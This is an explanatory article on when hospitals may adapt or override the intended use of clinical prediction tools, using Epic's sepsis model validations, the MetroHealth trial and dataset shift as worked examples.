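# When should deployers override a developer's intended use of an AI system?

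## What is an intended use, and what counts as overriding it?

The developer of an AI system is the organisation that builds it. The developer normally states the system's intended use, which covers its task, its users, the people whose data go into it, and the conditions under which it should run. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system. In medicine this is usually a hospital, or a health system that runs several hospitals, and hospitals often change what they receive. One hospital may reset the score that triggers a tool's alarms because too many of them are false. Another may try the tool on patients the developer did not have in mind.

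A local adaptation is any change that fits a system to its site, whether or not the developer allows it. An override is a use or change that the developer's specification forbids or does not cover. A hospital can have good reason to override, since some tools perform badly as supplied. But the hospital's own version may be untested, which could expose patients to weaknesses no one has identified.

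### From a patient's record to an alert

Much of the research concerns tools that warn of sepsis, a life-threatening condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) cite a 4% rise in mortality for each hour of delay in treatment. Related tools predict deterioration in general, where a hospital patient gets worse from any cause and, for example, needs intensive care or dies.

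Epic Systems, an American company that makes electronic health record software, supplies both kinds. It released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and the second in 2022. By Epic's own count, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2 in August 2025, and more than 100 organisations still used version 1 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

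Version 1 is a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and converts the sum into a score. Version 2 combines many small decision trees, and a hospital can train it on its own records. Every 15 minutes, the software uses the latest data on each patient, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medications, to compute a score from 0 to 100. When the score reaches the alert threshold, the software prompts a clinician to consider treatment.

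The Epic Deterioration Index works similarly, using 31 clinical measures. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* describes its use at Stanford Hospital, where a score of 65 triggers an alert to the patient's nurse and physician, who then hold a short structured meeting and go through a checklist. The Stanford team's protocol, *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, treats the model, the means of delivering its predictions, and the staff's routine for responding as three parts of one system. A hospital can alter any of the three, and it can change much about the last two without changing the model.

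### What a specification contains, and what rests on it

A specification is the developer's account of the intended use and its settings and limits. *Decision support interventions* (2024), a federal guide, reproduces a detailed list of its parts from the US certification rules for health record software. The developer of a predictive tool has to state its purpose, its intended patients and users, and its role in decisions, such as whether it informs, augments or replaces clinical management. The list also includes uses the developer cautions against, facts about the inputs and training data, and test results. Some entries can stay empty. If the developer has no validation on outside data to report, the software need only indicate that the information is not available.

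The published studies allow a rough reconstruction of the intended use of version 2 of the sepsis model. It is meant to warn clinicians before sepsis sets in when they are treating adults in the emergency department or admitted to the hospital. Its inputs are 66 features from the patient's record, and the human check is the clinician who receives the alert and decides what to do. The threshold is less settled, because Epic recommends 25 for a first evaluation but leaves the final number to each health system, according to Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*.

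Many specifications are less complete than that. *How AI should be used in radiology* (Van Leeuwen, Hedderich and colleagues, 2024) checked the intended use statements of 139 radiology products on the European market for six items: medical indication, body part, patient population, user, environment of use and operating principle. Seven statements included all six, and only 29 named the patient population. Thirteen contained disclaimers that conflicted with the product's own claims. One chest X-ray tool, for example, supplies a list of suspected findings but is "not intended to be used as a diagnostic device". A hospital cannot always tell from statements like these whether it is overriding the intended use. If the developer never named the patient population, using the tool on children counts as an override under the definition above, because the specification does not cover it, but the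 hospital could fairly reply that the developer set no limit.

Two of the assurances that can rest on a specification are measured performance and a regulator's authorisation. To measure performance, somebody runs the tool on particular patients at a particular threshold and counts the results. In Europe, van Leeuwen and colleagues point out, the clinical evidence behind a device's CE mark (the mark it needs for sale) concerns the intended use as the manufacturer stated it. US device law has its own definition of intended use. Many of the prediction tools inside health record software have no authorisation to lose, because they fall outside device review by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) notes.

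The last is a contractual promise from the developer to the hospital, and in the United States it will soon matter more. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that the federal health IT office finalised a rule in October 2026 that ends developers' duties to supply the details listed in the certification rules and to apply risk management to these tools. The rule takes effect on December 28, 2026. Part of the office's reasoning was that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" during care. Nonalgorithmic accepts this but replies that the cards' real readers were the hospital's purchasing, governance and safety teams, who will now have to write the same items into the purchase agreement and do so again with every model update. Without such a clause, a hospital may have no document it can use to judge its own departures from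 the intended use.

### How to measure performance

Suppose 1,000 patients pass through a hospital and 40 develop sepsis. The numbers below are invented but close to what Tuttle and colleagues found for version 2 across three Boston-area hospitals.

| | Develop sepsis | Do not develop sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 24 | 120 | 144 |
| Not flagged | 16 | 840 | 856 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

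Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, here 24 of 40, or 60%. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it leaves unflagged, here 840 of 960, or 87.5%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition, here 24 of 144, or about 17%. Staff at this hospital would answer five false alerts for every true one, even though the specificity looks high, because patients without sepsis outnumber those with it by 24 to 1.

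Suppose the hospital lowers its threshold, so that the system flags 32 of the 40 septic patients and 288 of the others. Sensitivity rises to 80%, specificity falls to 70% and PPV falls to 10%. The system now catches eight more septic patients but raises 168 more false alerts. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how serious a missed case is and how much attention the staff can spare, so the hospital can't decide from performance measures alone.

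AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The table's 40 patients with sepsis and 960 without form 38,400 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.86 would mean that the septic patient scores higher in about 33,000 of them. Unlike PPV, AUROC also does not depend on how common sepsis is. In a population with 80 septic patients per 1,000, the same model, with the same sensitivity and specificity, would give 48 true alerts and 115 false ones, raising PPV to 29%.

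Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If a well-calibrated model assigns a 10% risk to each of 100 patients, about ten of them will develop the condition. Dutta and colleagues warn that a score of 60 from Epic's sepsis model does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital that reads the score as a percentage will misjudge its patients' risk.

All of these figures also depend on what one counts. When Tuttle and colleagues took one score per hospital stay, usually the highest, they got an AUROC of 0.86 and a PPV of 14.5%. When they checked the same model's scores for the same patients hour by hour, to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one. A developer's figure and a hospital's figure may therefore differ even if no one has changed anything.

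### Six kinds of change

Moving the threshold takes the least work. Wong and colleagues studied version 2 at four health systems and found the threshold each would need to catch 60% of sepsis cases. It was 14 at the University of Michigan, 29 at Oregon Health & Science University, 35 at MetroHealth in Cleveland and 37 at Emory in Atlanta. A threshold borrowed from another hospital can be badly wrong. With Emory's threshold, for example, Michigan would miss more than the 40% of cases it misses at 14.

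Retraining is a deeper change. At Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts, Epic set the model's architecture, inputs and training settings. Dutta and colleagues then matched each input to its local equivalent and trained the model on about 250,000 of the health system's own patient encounters. Before deciding whether to use the retrained model, they ran a silent trial, in which it scored live patients but staff never saw the scores. They needed the trial because retraining produces a model whose performance nobody has measured, even when it keeps the developer's design.

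A hospital can also leave the model unchanged but apply it to new patients or a new purpose, and often it does both. In *Prediction of 48-h Intensive Care Unit Mortality in Hospitalized Cancer Patients*, researchers tested whether the Deterioration Index predicted death within 48 hours among cancer patients already in intensive care. Epic trained the index to predict a mixture of death, resuscitation and transfer to intensive care, according to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, and these patients had already been transferred. Other changes of purpose can be less obvious. A hospital that used its sepsis score to select cases for quality reporting would be relying on a different definition of sepsis from the one used to train the model. Vague specifications make such changes hard to spot. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, a guide for clinicians, calls "predicts deterioration"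 too vague a purpose for any tool and says the developer should name the action the tool should improve, such as a bedside reassessment or a transfer.

Changes to the human check or the workflow leave the model's scores alone but alter what happens in response to them. Stanford's meeting and checklist are one example, and muting is another. Many hospitals let staff silence a patient's alerts for some hours, and Wong and colleagues recommend silencing to reduce the number of alerts. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the hour-by-hour AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early, and the mute then covers the hours when a true one would have come. The simulation used scores that no clinician had seen, so it cannot show how staff would have behaved, but it does show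 that a setting that looks like a convenience can remove much of the model's ability to predict sepsis.

Finally, a hospital can restrict a tool or switch it off. The four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues stopped sending alerts from version 1 when version 2 arrived, but kept version 1 running for comparison. The researchers also discarded version 2's scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available, because Epic had found those scores unreliable.

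### Permitted or not, narrower or wider

Much of this is not an override, because Epic permits it. An Epic spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review, "Each organization chooses the threshold score." Customers could already tailor version 1 to their own practice, according to Epic in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. For version 2, Epic recommended that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use, according to documents described in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*. All four systems that Wong and colleagues studied had done this training. A hospital that runs the global version, the model as supplied, is further from Epic's advice than one that retrains it. Epic made some of these statements while answering criticism of its model, and leaving the tuning to customers suits Epic, but the statements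 are good enough evidence of what it permits. A hospital that added its own inputs or replaced the algorithm would go beyond that permission, because Epic reserves those changes to itself.

Whether a use is permitted is a poor guide to whether it is safe, though. Epic lets hospitals choose a threshold, so a hospital that picks one without testing it is still within the specification, but has no measured performance to rely on. A hospital may also have good evidence for an unapproved use, having tested it carefully on its own patients, and still lose whatever the regulator's authorisation or the contract gave it.

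A change can also narrow or widen the tool's use. Withholding unreliable scores, confining alerts to one ward and switching the tool off all narrow it. Adding new patients or purposes widens it, as does removing a human check, because the tool then plays a larger part in the decision. Retraining does neither, because it replaces the model without changing its range of use. Widening applies the tool to cases that the developer's evidence does not cover. Narrowing avoids that problem, but the patients left out lose whatever protection the tool gave them. At the University of Michigan, 30% of encounters with sepsis met the sepsis criteria within the first hour and before a blood count was available, so the model could not produce a reliable score for those patients before sepsis began.

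## What happened when hospitals used the first Epic sepsis model as supplied?

In 2021, 170 Epic customers, representing hundreds of hospitals, used version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. A hospital could choose the alert threshold and who received the alerts, but the model's weights were the same everywhere. Many hospitals have since moved to version 2, but more than 100 organisations were still running version 1 in August 2025, so the results below still matter to their patients.

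### The Michigan validation

Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic's documents gave an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan, whose hospital had supplied none of the development data, published what they described as the first independent validation. They analysed the model's scores for 27,697 adults over 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as septic if the record met either the surveillance criteria of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) or a combination of diagnosis codes, signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 hospitalisations, or 7%.

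The model's AUROC was 0.63 when calculated using only scores from before the onset of sepsis, well below Epic's range. At the hospital's threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18% of the total. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%. The model missed 1,709 septic patients, giving it a sensitivity of 33%. Its specificity was 83%. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that staff would have to evaluate eight patients to find one case, even if they responded only to each patient's first alert.

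Most of the septic patients whom the model did flag were already getting prompt care. Of the 843, 660 received timely antibiotics anyway. The other 183 are the ones an alert might have helped, and they amount to 7% of all patients with sepsis. (The researchers' phrase for this, "7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", is easy to misread as a share of the missed patients only.)

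### Why Epic's figures were higher

The most likely explanation is that clinicians' own judgement leaked into the model and into the way Epic tested it. The leak starts with the outcome labels, the record of which past patients had sepsis and when. Yasir Tarabichi, a lung specialist at the MetroHealth system in Cleveland, says in his talk *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (2021) that Epic counted patients as septic if they had a sepsis diagnosis together with a sepsis-specific order or a completed sepsis form, and set the model's target six hours before that point.

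Singh objected to how the developer defined both sepsis and its onset. Hospitals and departments bill differently, so billing codes don't reliably show who had sepsis. And if onset is the moment a clinician acts, the developer is training the model to predict when staff will recognise sepsis. Patients whose sepsis nobody recognised go into the training data as patients without it, although they are the ones who most need an alert.

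The inputs add to the problem. In *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Emily Barey, Epic's director of nursing informatics, told Siwicki that version 1 uses about 50 variables, including medication orders. Antibiotic orders are among them. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at noon. The order raises the score at the next update, and an alert appears at 12:15. If the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00, a tester will credit the model with predicting sepsis 45 minutes ahead, although the doctor had acted before the alert.

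How much this inflates the results depends on which scores the tester counts. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect at the same Michigan hospital, using 77,582 hospitalisations from 2018 to 2020, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. The study kept the model, the patients and the threshold of 6 the same and changed only the cut-off time for counting scores. The signs that a clinician suspected sepsis were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture (a test for microbes in the blood) or a lactate test (a test for signs that tissues lack oxygen).

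| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before that point and before any such order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The middle row nearly reproduces the 2021 result. The top row is better than anything Epic reported, but it includes scores from patients who already had sepsis. The model did no better than chance in the bottom row, which comes closest to what a hospital wants from an early warning. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, a clinician had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), Jenna Wiens, the study's corresponding author, said she suspects that some of the model's data "encodes, perhaps unintentionally,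 clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis".

Leakage probably does not account for the whole drop. An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data, since the typical septic patient had 22 laboratory and medication orders on record at the first sign of suspicion and 79 on meeting the criteria. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47. More than half of the Epic model's loss may therefore come from predicting earlier with less information. Kamran and colleagues did not test Epic's model with antibiotics removed, so the role of antibiotics remains a well-supported suspicion.

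The AUROC of 0.47 may also slightly understate how well the model performed. Kamran and colleagues used each patient's highest score before the cut-off. Patients without sepsis typically stayed for three or four days, whereas the typical septic patient met the criteria after five hours, so many patients without sepsis had more time to reach a high score. A lactate order also doesn't always mean that a clinician suspected sepsis, because 38% of those orders came from order sets, which are bundles of tests that clinicians request together. But when the researchers ignored test orders and cut off the scores only at the first order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUROC was still just 0.55.

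### Epic's reply

In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic said the Michigan researchers had used a "hypothetical" configuration and left out the tuning that hospitals should do before they turn the model on. It said a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team "that wants to cast a wide net", while a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses, who need fewer false alerts. It also said the model would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed.

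The argument about the threshold explains little of the result. The hospital's own operations committee had chosen 6 for its alerts, and Epic's recommended range was 5 to 8, as Kamran and colleagues note. A different threshold could not have raised the AUROC of 0.63. A higher threshold would have reduced false alerts, but the model already missed two thirds of septic patients at 6 and could only have missed more at 7 or 8. Epic acknowledges this trade-off in its statement.

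In a later study, Schertz and colleagues (2023) compared the model with three simpler scores at five hospitals. One was the Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome (SIRS) criteria, a checklist of temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and white blood cell count. Epic's model was more accurate than the others at higher thresholds, but its alerts came too late to be very useful, according to TechTarget's *Epic Sepsis Prediction Model Lacks Clinical Decision Support Timeliness*. The researchers wrote that it seemed to predict sepsis "long after the clinician has recognized possible sepsis". Epic replied that the study had shown its model was the most accurate of the scores, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*. Both statements can be true, because waiting for more evidence makes an alert more accurate but less useful.

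The 183 patients who received antibiotics late are a better argument for Epic, because an alert should prevent that delay. But to reach them, staff would have had to respond to 6,971 flagged hospitalisations, or about 38 for each of these patients. Some of the alerts may also have come too late to change treatment.

The dispute between Epic and Singh was narrower than the headlines suggested. Singh accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong and said they disagreed about what sepsis is and when it begins. The results of Kamran and colleagues support this, since the same model at the same hospital can have an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.47. Epic's choice was defensible as a description of its data, but a hospital that wants to treat patients sooner needs the figure from before staff have acted.

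Epic also rejected the charge of secrecy. It told Fierce Healthcare that administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and the inputs, and that customers could read the model's accuracy figures on a company website. Customers therefore had the means to check the model, but researchers and the public did not have the same access. Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) urged health systems to support data scientists who can do such checks, much as they support clinicians who adapt national guidelines to local patients, in *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the Michigan study.

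### Results at other hospitals

Michigan was a hard test for the model. In a 2023 research letter, Lyons and colleagues evaluated version 1 at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. It performed worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several conditions and more patients with cancer, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. Lyons and colleagues suggest that sepsis may be harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems, and that such models may be most useful at hospitals with less severely ill patients. Nine hospitals are too few to show which factor matters most, particularly as the factors tend to occur together, and the study period includes the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic.

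Wong and colleagues found a similar spread when they compared versions of the model. At their four health systems, version 1's AUROC before the onset of sepsis ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, with the best result slightly above Epic's own range. Even so, PPV was only 7% to 14% at the threshold that caught 60% of cases. They also report that version 1, unlike its successor, did not maintain moderate performance when they counted only scores from before clinicians recognised sepsis.

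In *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two county emergency departments in Houston where the alerts were live throughout 2023. The threshold was again 6, which they describe as Epic's recommendation. The model raised an alert in 7,183 of 145,885 encounters. Only 550 of these patients developed sepsis within six hours, Epic's prediction window, which gives a PPV of 7.6%. Sensitivity was 14.7%. Over the whole hospital stay, PPV was 31% and sensitivity was 41%, but half of the alerts in septic patients came after the sepsis had begun, and the median lead time was zero minutes.

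The Houston alerts may have influenced the results, because the researchers' definition of sepsis required orders for blood cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to place them. If so, some alerts were counted as correct only because they prompted these orders, and the true PPV would be even lower.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026), by researchers at the New York health system Northwell Health, pooled 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools, covering 2.3 million patients at 34 sites. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that the average AUROC was 0.65 for the sepsis model, 0.79 for the Deterioration Index, 0.76 for a score meant to identify patients who may need end-of-life care, 0.70 for unplanned readmission and 0.62 for missed appointments. All the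 averages were lower than Epic's figures, and those for the sepsis, readmission and end-of-life models were also below Epic's reported confidence intervals, the ranges in which it expected the true values to lie.

Epic answered that most of the studies had tested its first-generation models and that its current sepsis model allows for local training. It added that the paper's main conclusion, that such tools need local validation and customisation, matches the guidance it gives customers. The first point is fair, and it means the 0.65 mainly reflects version 1. The average also combines 22 studies of five tools, only some of them about sepsis, with different patients and methods. Tuttle and colleagues note that earlier outside tests of version 1 gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83. A hospital can't tell from the average where in that range its own result will fall. The more robust finding is that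 outside testers usually got lower figures than the developer.

### The MetroHealth trial

*Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial of version 1 in MetroHealth's main emergency department. Unlike the studies above, it measured whether patients did better when staff saw the alerts.

A committee of the hospital's emergency physicians, pharmacists, infection specialists and informatics staff first ran the model silently for nine months. At a threshold of 5, it would have raised alerts for 1,644 emergency encounters. Among patients with a suspected infection, it flagged 89.5% of those who died or spent three days in intensive care, with a specificity of 68.4% and a PPV of 27%. These figures are not comparable with Michigan's, because they exclude false alerts about patients with no suspected infection. A more useful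 finding for the committee was that 53.6% of the alerts came before the patient had received antibiotics, so they could have prompted earlier treatment. The hospital then standardised its response to sepsis, brought pharmacists into it and trained the staff.

From August to December 2019, the last digit of each patient's internal identification number determined whether staff saw an alert when the score reached 5. For 285 patients, a flag appeared on the department's tracking board and a pharmacist received a notification. For the other 313, the software recorded the alert without showing it to anyone. The median time from arrival to antibiotics was 2.3 hours with the alert and 3.0 hours without it. Patients in the alert group also spent more of the following 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. Both differences were statistically significant. Staff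 gave antibiotics and intravenous fluids to similar shares of patients in both groups, so the faster treatment did not come from treating more patients.

This is much stronger evidence of benefit than a before-and-after comparison, where a general improvement in care can look like an effect of the tool. For example, Cull, Brevetta and colleagues (2023), in *Epic Sepsis Model Inpatient Predictive Analytic Tool*, found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after one centre began screening with the model, but they call their study "hypothesis generating" because it lacked a stricter design.

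The trial also has limits, since it took place in one emergency department and staff knew which patients had a flag. In the alert group 6.0% died within 28 days, against 9.9% in the other group. With so few deaths, the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.077), so the data don't establish Barey's claim to Siwicki that the alert patients "lived longer". She also said that the results were good enough for the trial to end early. Trials that stop early because of good results tend to overstate the benefit, so the true gain may be smaller than 42 minutes.

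### How a weak predictor can still help

The trial and the Michigan studies seem to contradict each other because they measured different things. The Michigan studies reported AUROC, which describes how well a model ranks patients. The trial measured how fast a department treated the patients flagged by its model. Much of the delay in treating sepsis comes after somebody suspects it, while a doctor decides on treatment and orders the drug, the pharmacy prepares it, and a nurse gives it.

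Tarabichi's slides divide the gain into two steps. The median time from the alert to the antibiotic order was 36 minutes in the alert group and 84 minutes in the other group. The median time from the order to the first dose was 24 minutes in the alert group and 42 in the other. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics has already decided to treat, so the model's ability to predict sepsis can't explain the time saved after the order. More plausibly, the pharmacist knew about the patient and had the drug ready sooner. An alert that only repeats what a doctor already suspects can still be useful if it also informs a colleague who can act on it.

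How much a false alert disrupts staff matters as much. MetroHealth showed an unobtrusive flag on a screen that staff already watched, and averaged fewer than 12 alerts a day. In Houston, the same model interrupted physicians and nurses with a pop-up when they opened the patient's chart. A PPV too low for a pop-up may be acceptable for a flag that a pharmacist can check and dismiss. Tarabichi thinks that limiting the model to the emergency department also helped, because it raised the share of alerts that were correct.

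MetroHealth did not override Epic's intended use. It left the model's weights unchanged, chose a threshold from the bottom of Epic's recommended range and used the tool in only one department. Its threshold was lower than the one Epic had called low at Michigan, which is further evidence that Michigan's problem was not the threshold itself. But Epic was right that the best threshold depends on who receives the alert, and a team with a pharmacist on call for sepsis can handle the extra alerts that a low threshold produces.

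The trial didn't test whether the team needed this model. Epic's model had flagged the patients in both groups, so there was no comparison with a simpler trigger linked to the same pharmacist. In the silent run, Epic's model looked better than the usual bedside scores. The SIRS criteria, for instance, had a similar sensitivity of 91% but a specificity of just 13%, though those figures came from another study with different patients. At Michigan, the simple model that Kamran and colleagues built from vital signs and other basic data did about as well as Epic's. A simple rule with a good response routine could quite possibly have achieved much of the same gain. PSQH's *How to Use an Early Warning System for Sepsis* reports that Tarabichi told the trade outlet HealthLeaders that health systems are now more likely to improve sepsis outcomes by improving their current processes.

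The software alone doesn't seem to guarantee the benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study by Burgin and colleagues in which the same model didn't improve the time to antibiotics. A hospital that still runs version 1 can't count on MetroHealth's result unless it has a comparable response to alerts, and even then it would need to measure its own time to treatment. A hospital where the alerts do trigger such a response would be hasty to switch the model off because of its AUROC, since patients could lose the faster treatment.

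## Why does a model that worked for its developer fail elsewhere?

A prediction model learns from one group of patients and is then used on another. If the groups differ in a way that affects its predictions, its accuracy changes even if the model doesn't. Researchers call such a difference dataset shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) traces it to changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in people's behaviour. The letter's supplement includes the example of a model that predicts how rheumatoid arthritis will progress. Its AUROC was 0.91 at a university hospital and 0.74 at a public safety-net hospital, which mainly serves poorer patients.

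Three probabilities help separate the causes of failure. Let x stand for all the data the model uses about a patient, such as temperature and laboratory results, and let y be 1 if the patient develops sepsis and 0 if not. P(x) describes how common each value of x is among a hospital's patients. P(y) is the prevalence of sepsis, or the share of all patients who develop it. P(y|x), the probability of y given x, is the share who develop sepsis among patients with the same x. A risk model is meant to estimate P(y|x). Averaging P(y|x) over all of a hospital's patients gives P(y), so a change in one of the three usually changes another. Real hospitals rarely have a shift in only one of them, but each kind of shift worsens different measures of performance.

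### Changed patients

Suppose a new hospital has a different mix of patients, P(x), but patients with the same signs have the same risk as before, P(y|x). A model that estimated the risks correctly will still be well calibrated, but its AUROC can fall sharply.

A model can give every patient exactly the right risk of sepsis and still rank patients less well at one hospital than at another, because the patients at one are more alike in risk. For example, 10.5% of patients might develop sepsis at each of two hospitals. If half of the first hospital's patients have a risk of 1% and half a risk of 20%, the AUROC is 0.75, counting ties as half. If half of the second hospital's patients have a risk of 9% and half a risk of 12%, the AUROC is 0.54.

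*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) cites a test of 104 models for cardiovascular disease. The median AUROC was 0.76 in the development data and 0.64 in outside data. Adjusting for differences between the patients raised the second figure to 0.68, so about a third of the loss came from the outside patients being more alike. The Wells score, a checklist for deep vein thrombosis (a type of blood clot), is a starker case. Its developers designed it for outpatients, and it did only slightly better than chance among hospital inpatients, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

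The same effect may explain part of the Epic models' uneven record. Version 1 did worse at hospitals with sicker patients, and version 2 shows a similar pattern. Version 2's AUROC was 0.82 at the University of Michigan, where 39% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and 0.90 at Emory, where 72% did. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops during a hospital stay, often on top of other illnesses. A low AUROC at a hospital full of very sick people therefore means that the scores are little help in deciding whom to see first, but it doesn't prove that the model has the risks wrong.

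Calibration is reliable only for kinds of patients that appear often enough in the training data. If that data included no transplant patients, the model's score for one is a guess based on people with similar readings but different physiology.

### Changed prevalence

Now suppose that septic patients look the same at both hospitals, and so do patients without sepsis, but sepsis is rarer at the second. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC stay the same, but PPV falls, and a short derivation shows by how much.

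Out of N patients, N × prevalence have the condition, and the model flags a share of them equal to its sensitivity. The other N × (1 − prevalence) do not have it, and the model wrongly flags a share equal to 1 − specificity. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts cancels N and gives:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Take a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.88, and apply the same model to 10,000 patients at each of two hospitals:

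| | Prevalence 7% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 700 | 200 |
| True alerts | 420 | 120 |
| False alerts | 1,116 | 1,176 |
| PPV | 27% | 9% |

With the same model, staff at the first hospital answer fewer than three false alerts for every true one, while staff at the second answer almost ten.

Two real sites come close to this comparison. At Oregon Health & Science University, sepsis occurred in 6.4% of the encounters that Wong and colleagues analysed, and version 2 had a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 88% and a PPV of 26%. At the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied, sepsis occurred in only 3.3% of hospitalisations, and the PPV was 14.5% even though sensitivity and specificity were almost the same, at 62% and 87.6%. The formula reproduces both PPVs to within a percentage point.

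Prevalence also affects calibration. Suppose a set of signs means a 10% risk at the hospital with 7% prevalence. By Bayes' rule, the same signs mean a risk of about 3% at the hospital with 2% prevalence. A model that still predicts 10% there overstates the risk more than threefold, even though it ranks patients equally well.

A hospital can't predict its PPV from prevalence alone, though. MetroHealth had the lowest prevalence of the four systems, 1.8%, and a PPV of 20%, while Michigan had a prevalence of 4.1% and a PPV of 13%. At the threshold where the model caught 60% of cases, it wrongly flagged 4% of MetroHealth's patients without sepsis and 17% of Michigan's. MetroHealth's easier mix of patients more than made up for the rarity of sepsis.

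### A changed link between signs and outcome

A shift in P(y|x) is usually the most damaging, because the relationship the model learned no longer holds. If a high white blood cell count separated septic patients from the rest in the training data but doesn't at the new site, the weight the model gives it only adds noise. Sensitivity, specificity, AUROC and calibration can all suffer. A new threshold won't fix the ranking, because patients with higher scores are no longer reliably at greater risk.

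The link between a clinical variable and sepsis can differ between wards of the same hospital. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* compared nine services at one institution. In the emergency department, 95.1% of the clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis, but in intensive care only 37.7% did. Common markers such as white cell count and creatinine, a measure of kidney function, failed to separate septic from non-septic episodes in some services. Only lactate separated them in all nine. These percentages call for some caution, because a service with fewer patients will show fewer significant associations even if the underlying links are the same. But the fixed-rule scores also lost accuracy in the services where their component variables were more weakly linked to sepsis, which chance alone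 would not easily explain. The machine learning models lost less accuracy.

Treatment can also change the link between patients' recorded risk factors and their chance of falling ill. In an example from Finlayson and colleagues, a model that predicted cardiovascular risk in England became badly calibrated as more people took statins, which lower the risk of heart disease. Patients with the same recorded risk factors had become less likely to fall ill.

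### Changed recording and treatment habits

Much of the health record data that a model uses describes what staff did rather than the patient's body. Finlayson and colleagues cite research by Agniel and others which found that, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more for prediction than the result. A test ordered at three in the morning suggests that a clinician was worried. If the hospital then adds that test to a standard bundle for every admission, the order no longer indicates worry, but the model still treats it as if it does. Risk scores rise across the ward, and calibration and specificity deteriorate. Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model used medication orders as inputs, so it is vulnerable to this kind of shift when a hospital changes its prescribing routine.

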